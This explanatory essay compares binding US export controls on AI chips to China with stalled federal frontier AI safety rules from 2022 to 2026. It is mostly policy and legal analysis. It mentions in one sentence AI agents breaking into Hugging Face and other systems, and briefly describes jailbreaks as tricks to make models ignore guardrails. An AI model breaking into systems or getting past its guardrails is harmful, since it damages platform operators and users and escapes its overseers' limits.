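# Why US chip export controls became binding while frontier AI safety rules stalled

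## How binding have the chip controls been since 2022?

Since October 2022 the US government has used enforceable rules to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. No federal law requires the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to meet safety standards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sets a performance threshold for AI chips, and companies need a license to export chips above it to listed countries. BIS normally refuses a license under a "presumption of denial" but may well grant one under "case-by-case review." It can switch between these policies without changing the threshold, so Chinese buyers' access to American chips can narrow, widen and narrow again while a control remains in force for years.

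A binding rule has legal force, exposes violators to a penalty and changes what firms do. The chip controls have had legal force at almost every step. It is harder to establish whether they exposed violators to penalties and changed what firms did, and the answer varies from year to year.

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

BIS issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It covered certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them, including the A100 and H100, two data-center chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then offered China two modified chips, the A800 and H800, on which it had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. The rule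 therefore changed which chips Nvidia offered China, but Nvidia kept its customers there.

BIS restricted the redesigned chips a year later, in a rule that took effect on November 17, 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The rule dropped link speed as a test, since Nvidia had shown how easily a designer could lower it, and added a limit on "performance density". Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that without such a limit, a buyer could order more of a smaller chip and combine them. BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China to some forty countries, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the chips were going. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS had seen Chinese entities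 use third countries to obtain restricted items. License applications for China faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia designed another set of chips to comply with the new rule, including the H20, which had fewer cores than the H100 but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it was better suited to running trained models than to training new ones.

In December 2024 BIS turned to the inputs China needed to make its own chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI processor) and added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign firms that need a license for American goods. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This change brought South Korean memory makers working in China under the controls.

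A Congressional Research Service chronology describes one completed enforcement case. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Those sales were of software and ran from 2015 to 2021, before any of these controls existed. In September 2025 the chronology still listed an open investigation, begun in 2022, into whether the toolmaker Applied Materials had supplied the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. Export law also ties much of a seller's liability to what it knew about the end use, which protects a company whose chips are diverted several sales later.

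### A rule that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious rule of the series but had the least effect. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as a worldwide licensing scheme. It exempted the United States and 18 close partners, capped the computing power that most other countries could buy, and kept the presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. It also controlled exports of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

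Most of the rule's duties were to begin on May 15, 2025, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Accounts from that year, including the Congressional Research Service's, often call this a rescission, but BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. For those eighteen months the rule had legal force but no prospect of a penalty, so it did not bind anyone in the ordinary sense. This was not quite the same as having no rule, because some of its provisions had restated older guidance, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing doubt over which parts still applied.

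### The H20: a ban for three months

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed so that it wouldn't need one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* puts Nvidia's write-off at $5.5 billion and the exposure of its smaller rival AMD, on the comparable MI308, at about $800 million. The effect was immediate, and judged by how they changed conduct, the controls were as binding as they have ever been.

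Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, reports that officials told Nvidia in July 2025 that they would grant licenses to sell the H20 to China, after the administration had insisted for weeks that the chip was not up for negotiation in its trade talks with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then acknowledged that it had been, calling it "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Washington wanted rare-earth minerals in return. BIS also lifted controls on chip-design software in July, two months after imposing them, once China had agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and the MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, though the legality of this arrangement is disputed.

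Sales then met obstacles in both Washington and Beijing. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up* relayed a Reuters report that the licenses were stuck in the department's worst backlog in thirty years. Beijing had also begun to discourage purchases. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20, and in September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The Congressional Research Service interprets this partly as bargaining for better chips. In early December, after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Senator Mike Rounds said the company was not selling chips in China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). A license requirement remained in force throughout, but from August onward it is hard to say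 how much of the lost trade was due to Washington and how much to Beijing.

The US also tightened some controls in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List in March and 23 more in September, and it warned firms that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US controls. It also issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but BIS (2025) suspended that rule for a year in November. The Commerce Department added no entities to the list for thirteen months starting in October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the department had held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, among others.

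### The H200: approved, and mostly not delivered

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and that the US government would collect a 25% fee. Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025) reports that he argued the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

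The legal change followed on January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An applicant had to certify that American customers would face no delay, that its total shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States, and that the buyer would screen remote users of the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test each shipment before it left, though it could test a sample.

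In the paperwork for that rule, BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they are not certain to be refused. The earlier presumption of denial had therefore been deterring some applications, which never appeared in any count of refusals.

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records that show how BIS used its new discretion. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon names all four companies as linked to China's military. But *November 2026 US Tech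 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May 11.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the same committee that deliveries of the H200 had begun but that "very few" had shipped, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China.

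An export license allows a shipment but doesn't require one. After BIS approves a license, the exporter still has to get its chips through the testing laboratory and meet the supply conditions, the buyer has to want the chips on those terms, and the buyer's government has to tolerate the purchase. Beijing's conduct over the H20 showed that it might not tolerate such purchases. Huang had said in December 2025 that Chinese customers would no longer accept degraded chips. The records mark orders as "not shipped", which could reflect any of these obstacles or the short time between approval and the cut-off date.

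Almost none of the 880,000 chips were delivered to China, but this does not prove that the controls held. US policy had loosened considerably, and BIS had approved very large orders for companies on a Pentagon list. The chips mostly stayed out of China at least partly because of a decision made outside the US government.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese developer that cannot buy restricted chips directly can still get access to them in two ways. Smugglers can bring the chips in through a third country, which is illegal. Or the developer can rent computing power over the internet from chips kept in a third country. The rules did not clearly forbid this until November 2026.

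The smuggling of chips into China is no longer in serious dispute. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled there but denied that the company had ever knowingly diverted any. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him attributing the problem to "our customers' customers' customer". Nobody at the hearing offered a reliable figure for the quantity smuggled, and without one it is hard to say how much of the controls' effect smuggling undoes.

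The most prominent case, still an allegation, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting AI chips to China. According to a government statement summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents on the case; a Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still looking.

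The case became a political crisis on October 29, 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He acknowledged an affair but has denied giving her sensitive information. He resigned on November 12 and returned eleven days later, after Trump had pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that China calls the spying accusation groundless and that the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on it.

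On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, ten days after Bessent publicly complained that it had not yet done so. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and Alibaba calls that listing erroneous in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect, because the department left out a designation that extends it to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers those chips, and Megaspeed's applications now face a presumption of denial. That seems the better reading of the law. But if Nvidia followed its own no-sale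 list, it had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the government acted.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a new interim final rule on November 16, 2026, four days after Huang's resignation, and it took effect three days later. The scandal may well have decided the date, but it can hardly have produced the contents. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in The National Law Review, calls the rule "long-awaited". It mainly targeted the rental route, which BIS had left open when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

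The central provision requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, a small cluster for a company that trains large models. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.

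BIS also now requires chip suppliers to find out who a foreign data center's customers are. If the data center will not or cannot say, the law presumes that the supplier knew the chips needed a license. The rule also covers chips already in place. A data center that later starts renting above the threshold to Chinese firms needs authorization, and one that was already doing so on November 19 had 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

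The same document added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a license, with an exception for American companies operating there. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45 countries.

Companies may also face penalties for past conduct. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS asserts that an older control had always covered data centers where a Chinese firm remotely used more than half of the computing. BIS advised companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. If the claims stand, a good deal of business that operators believed was lawful was illegal.

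Firms reacted within days. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licenses, the Financial Times reported, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. These are early press reports, but they describe the kind of change a binding rule should produce.

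It was only partly a tightening. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights. Computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt if the operator reports it. The United Arab Emirates kept a presumption of approval. BIS will review data-center licenses case by case, as it did when it approved the 880,000 chips. Several members of Congress evidently do not trust that discretion and want to write stricter limits into the annual defense bill.

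### Tight, loose, tight again

The controls were only partly binding in their first year, when Nvidia could sell China a slightly slower chip. They became much more binding in November 2023, and were most binding between April and July 2025, when the H20 was also off the market. From then until November 2026 they were weak compared with what they had been. The administration traded one restriction for minerals, took a share of revenue for lifting it, approved a stronger chip, stopped adding to the Entity List and left the rental route open. Since November 19, 2026, the controls have been tighter again and in one respect broader than ever, though it is not yet clear how BIS will decide the new applications.

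Even when the controls were weakest, a company had to ask BIS for permission before selling an H200 to Tencent, and BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that sellers asked to send. So the contrast with frontier AI safety rules does not depend on the controls having always been strict. But the loosening needs explaining as much as the controls do. US policy tightened in October 2022 and loosened in July 2025, although China was the declared concern and BIS had the same statutory powers both times.

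## How far have frontier AI safety rules stalled?

No federal statute requires developers of frontier AI models to test them, report accidents involving them or get permission before releasing them. Since 2023 the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, apart from one reporting requirement that lasted less than fifteen months. Several states have passed binding laws during that time.

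Frontier AI safety rules have a mixed result on the three tests used for the chip controls: legal force, a penalty for breach and a change in what firms do. The main federal arrangements have no legal force, yet developers have held back releases while officials looked at their models. The state laws have legal force, but they mostly require what the largest developers were already doing.

### Promises and one reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

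In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to make voluntary commitments. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft. More companies joined that September. A White House fact sheet reproduced on Longterm Wiki presents the commitments as a stopgap while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". No agency could enforce them, so a company that refused to sign, or signed and then skipped a test, risked only some damage to its reputation.

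The regulatory action was an executive order of October 30, 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, among other things. President Trump revoked the order, including its reporting requirement, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* notes that those results would have covered "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get a model to ignore its safety guardrails. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic fell out over this kind of flaw, and they had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

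Some testing continued by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results. Axios puts the operating budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office responsible for this work, at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI action plan.

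### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says Mythos and a similar OpenAI system reshaped the administration's approach. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026) reports that in late May the president postponed a signing ceremony for an order similar to the one he signed less than two weeks later. The signed version asks developers for about a month of access to their models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

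Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early.

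This review is narrow. The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum, and they end when the model is released to the trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

Nobody can force a developer to undergo the review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It attaches no consequence to refusal. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could leave gaps if major developers stay out, officials define covered models narrowly, or the time allowed is too short to find the risks.

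Developers that take part have few protections. The government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for answering them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer has limited ability to challenge an NSA decision that its model is covered.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not check whether a developer had kept to the terms.

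The order has no legal force and carries no penalty. Its effect on conduct is harder to judge, because developers soon began to behave as if they needed approval. Axios reports that by July, both OpenAI and Anthropic had got the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

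Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That action probably did more to produce this caution than the order itself. It showed every other developer that the government had means of pressure the order did not mention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

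The pressure on developers resembles licensing, but a licensing law would normally set criteria for approval and let refused applicants appeal. It would also still apply if the administration lost interest. Even so, formal rules do not always bind more than informal ones. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied, so the rule hardly bound anyone. Developers, however, now wait for a review they can legally skip.

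### The White House Accord

In July 2026 many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other breaches by AI agents became known around the same time. The main federal response was another voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29.

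Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them independently. A committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

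The companies kept control of most of the accord's details. The document creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own controls and who examines them, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. They also accept that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

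Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and notes that it does not appear to cover the wider AI industry. No rule required companies to sign, and signatories can withdraw without penalty.

The closest thing to a legal threat comes from outside the Accord, from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and is already investigating several AI companies. A company that told customers about audits it had never commissioned might face a deception claim. But that would be ordinary consumer law, applied only after a company had made a false statement, and it would not require any company to have an audit.

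The Accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. Semafor still described the Accord as nonbinding after the meeting, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to say whether the promises would change what the companies do.

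Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials in October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Baker Botts, part of its task is to consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. That review could eventually lead to enforcement, but it creates no new duty.

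### What the states require

California came close to adopting a much stronger rule, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued for penalties tied to the cost of training.

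Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less. Since January 2026, developers that have trained a model above the same computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year have had to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

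SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and a developer that doesn't can be fined. This gives the law more force than a pure disclosure rule. But the developer writes the framework, so it can comply by setting weak requirements and meeting them.

SB 53's effect on developers' conduct is hard to isolate because the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks and test results before California required them to. The law makes it harder for them to stop and may have improved what they publish, but no company has had to withdraw a product from a market because of it, whereas export controls forced Nvidia to withdraw the H20 from China.

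New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further on verification. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists it with SB 53 as a law that requires incident reporting. From 2028, SB 315 will also require an independent audit every year, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the new frontier rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie. Tam calls these compliance audits. They check whether the developer has met its obligations, but do not judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

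Connecticut has a narrower law, which deals with internal channels for reporting risks and the protection of whistleblowers.

In its original form, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that met their safety standards. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm. The bill is not among the state laws in Tam's survey. Because certification was voluntary, the original version would not have required developers to meet the standards even if enacted.

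Through these laws, a few state legislatures can for most purposes set a disclosure rule for the whole American industry, unless Congress overrides them. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and none is likely to give up the New York market to avoid filing reports.

### How a bill failed in Utah

The White House has also worked against state rules, including one from a member of its own party. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored HB 286. It would have covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had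 a million monthly users and were likely to reach minors would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee with no votes against. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

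The sequence suggests that the letter mattered, though it doesn't prove that the Senate would have passed the bill without it. The fight doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the party's primary and won with 69.5% of the vote.

HB 286 was also modest. Apart from its provisions on children, it was close to California law already in force, and it would not have let Utah block any model. The administration's opposition therefore extended beyond strict safety standards to a state requirement to publish a plan and report incidents, when no federal law required either.

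### The position in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Duty on the developer | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Test before release, share information on risks, protect model weights | None | July 2023 |
| Executive order of October 2023 | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Share safety test results with the government | None since revocation | October 30, 2023 |
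| Executive order of June 2026 | In effect, voluntary for developers | None; a developer may offer up to 30 days' access | None | June 2, 2026 |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls, checking team, outside auditor, board committee | None | September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Would have depended on training cost | Never took effect |
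| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed May 2026 | Report incidents, undergo an annual independent audit | Not specified by Tam | Audits from 2028 |
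| California SB 813 | Introduced 2025; not in Tam's survey | None as introduced; voluntary certification | None for staying out | None |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate, 2026 | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents within 15 days | Never took effect | Never took effect |

Efforts to impose a statutory duty on developers have stalled at the federal level. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer of 2026, including one on incident reporting and audits for advanced models, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The main federal proposals had still not become law in early December.

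Some states have binding rules, and California's has been in force for almost a year. Most of these rules require developers to disclose what they are doing or let an auditor check it. Of the measures in the table, only SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that was too dangerous, and Newsom vetoed it. An exporter must ask BIS before sending an H200 to China, and BIS can refuse. No American statute gives an agency the same power over the release of a frontier model at home.

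## Did existing legal authority make the difference?

When BIS decided to restrict AI chips in 2022, it already had a statute that allowed it to. An official who wanted developers to meet safety standards before releasing a model had no comparable law. That difference suggests a simple explanation for why the government treated chips and models so differently:

1. BIS already had the power to restrict chip exports.
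2. No federal agency had the power to set safety standards for AI models.
3. The executive branch can use a power it already has more easily than Congress can pass a law.
4. So the government regulated chips first and hardly regulated models at all.

The three premises are broadly true. The conclusion is less certain, because BIS also claimed legal authority when it tried to write rules for models, and those rules still failed.

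### How BIS makes a chip control

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction, whether the exporter is American or foreign. Congress left the choice of items to the executive branch. The Commerce Department, consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and uses that it considers a threat. It can require licenses, attach conditions to them and revoke them. It can also notify a single company by letter that it needs a license, and take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit.

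ECRA sets some limits. For example, it forbids any fee for considering a license application, which is relevant to the disputed deals that give the government a share of chip sales to China.

In its October 2022 rule, BIS added entries to its control list that defined, by technical performance, which chips, computers and chipmaking machines would need a license for China. For the same rule, a committee of officials from several departments approved tighter restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. That list is easier to tighten than to loosen because the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

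ECRA also requires the President to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations and to explain why. The changes don't need either committee's approval. The White House budget office reviews "significant" regulations before agencies issue them, but BIS classified this rule as outside that category because it concerned a military or foreign affairs function.

The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on October 7, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Other parts followed on October 12 and 21. The public could comment until December 12, weeks after the whole rule had taken effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) estimated that the rule would add about 1,700 license applications a year. A rule with that much effect on business would normally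 remain a proposal for months.

Congress had let BIS act quickly, but officials still had to decide that the matter was urgent enough to do so. ECRA has a separate, slower procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", which includes a period for public comment. BIS declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment, citing the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

### The exemption from ordinary procedure

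Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), most federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and allow some time before the final rule takes effect. A company harmed by the rule can then ask a federal court to set it aside, for instance because the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored evidence.

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS's work under ECRA from the requirements on public comment and the provisions on court review, with narrow exceptions for penalty proceedings.

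ECRA's exemption from court review is probably more valuable than its exemption from public comment. The APA already lets any agency skip public comment on a rule that involves a military or foreign affairs function, and BIS also relied on that exception in 2022, so it could probably have skipped the comment period without ECRA. But that exception would still have let a company challenge the finished rule in court as arbitrary. ECRA blocks such challenges under the APA, although a company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution.

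Congress included the same exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, long before AI chips were a concern. A volume from the National Academies Press describes that act as the only major export-control statute that shielded the Commerce Department from APA court review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* preserves the act's statement that Congress wanted export rules to be issued in proposed form for public comment "to the extent practicable". When Congress replaced the act in 2018, it kept the exemption but left that statement out of the new section on procedure.

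### How the rules reach chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so controls on goods leaving the United States would do little by themselves. BIS applies its controls to these chips through the foreign direct product rule.

Under the version that BIS wrote for advanced chips in 2022, a foreign-made chip needs a license if it meets three conditions:

- **Performance:** the chip is above the threshold on the control list.
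- **Origin:** the maker used certain American technology or software, or made the chip in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology.
- **Destination:** the seller knows that the chip, or a product containing it, is going to China.

American law can apply to a chip that contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) quotes a former BIS official who says that every chip factory in the world uses at least some American tools, and that one such tool is enough to bring every wafer on the production line under American law.

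BIS wrote a similar rule for parts going into Chinese supercomputers, and another for the 28 organizations on the Entity List. The agency explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology were made outside the United States, where ordinary controls would not have applied.

BIS also interpreted its powers over people broadly. ECRA lets the government control what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. In 2022 BIS used this power to require Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the equipment is not under US jurisdiction and the Americans cannot tell what the chips are for. It reasoned that advanced chips help in designing such weapons, and that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so nobody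 can reliably separate the two.

It takes several steps to get from a power over nuclear weapons to a license requirement for servicing machines in a chip factory. ECRA is broad, but some of its reach in practice comes from officials who were willing to interpret it broadly. AI models also raise the question of how far officials would stretch the powers they had.

### Why presidents choose export controls

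Bradford and her co-authors offer the fullest version of the argument from legal authority. They compare how the United States, China and the European Union compete over chips. They expect the United States to keep preferring export controls, which the executive branch can run by itself, to large subsidies, which need money from Congress. They write that the main constraints on export controls are "more political than legal".

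The article's most useful evidence concerns American investment in Chinese technology. Many members of Congress wanted the government to screen such investment, but business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce objected, and Congress had not passed a bill when the article appeared. President Biden acted without one in August 2023, issuing an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The Treasury Department completed the regulations in October 2024. Congress and the White House were dealing with the same rival and much the same technology, but only the executive branch, which could act under an existing law, produced a rule.

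That is good evidence that delegated power is easier to use than legislation. It also suggests that chip controls did not depend on ECRA alone. Without ECRA, a determined president could probably have used IEEPA to restrict at least some chip sales.

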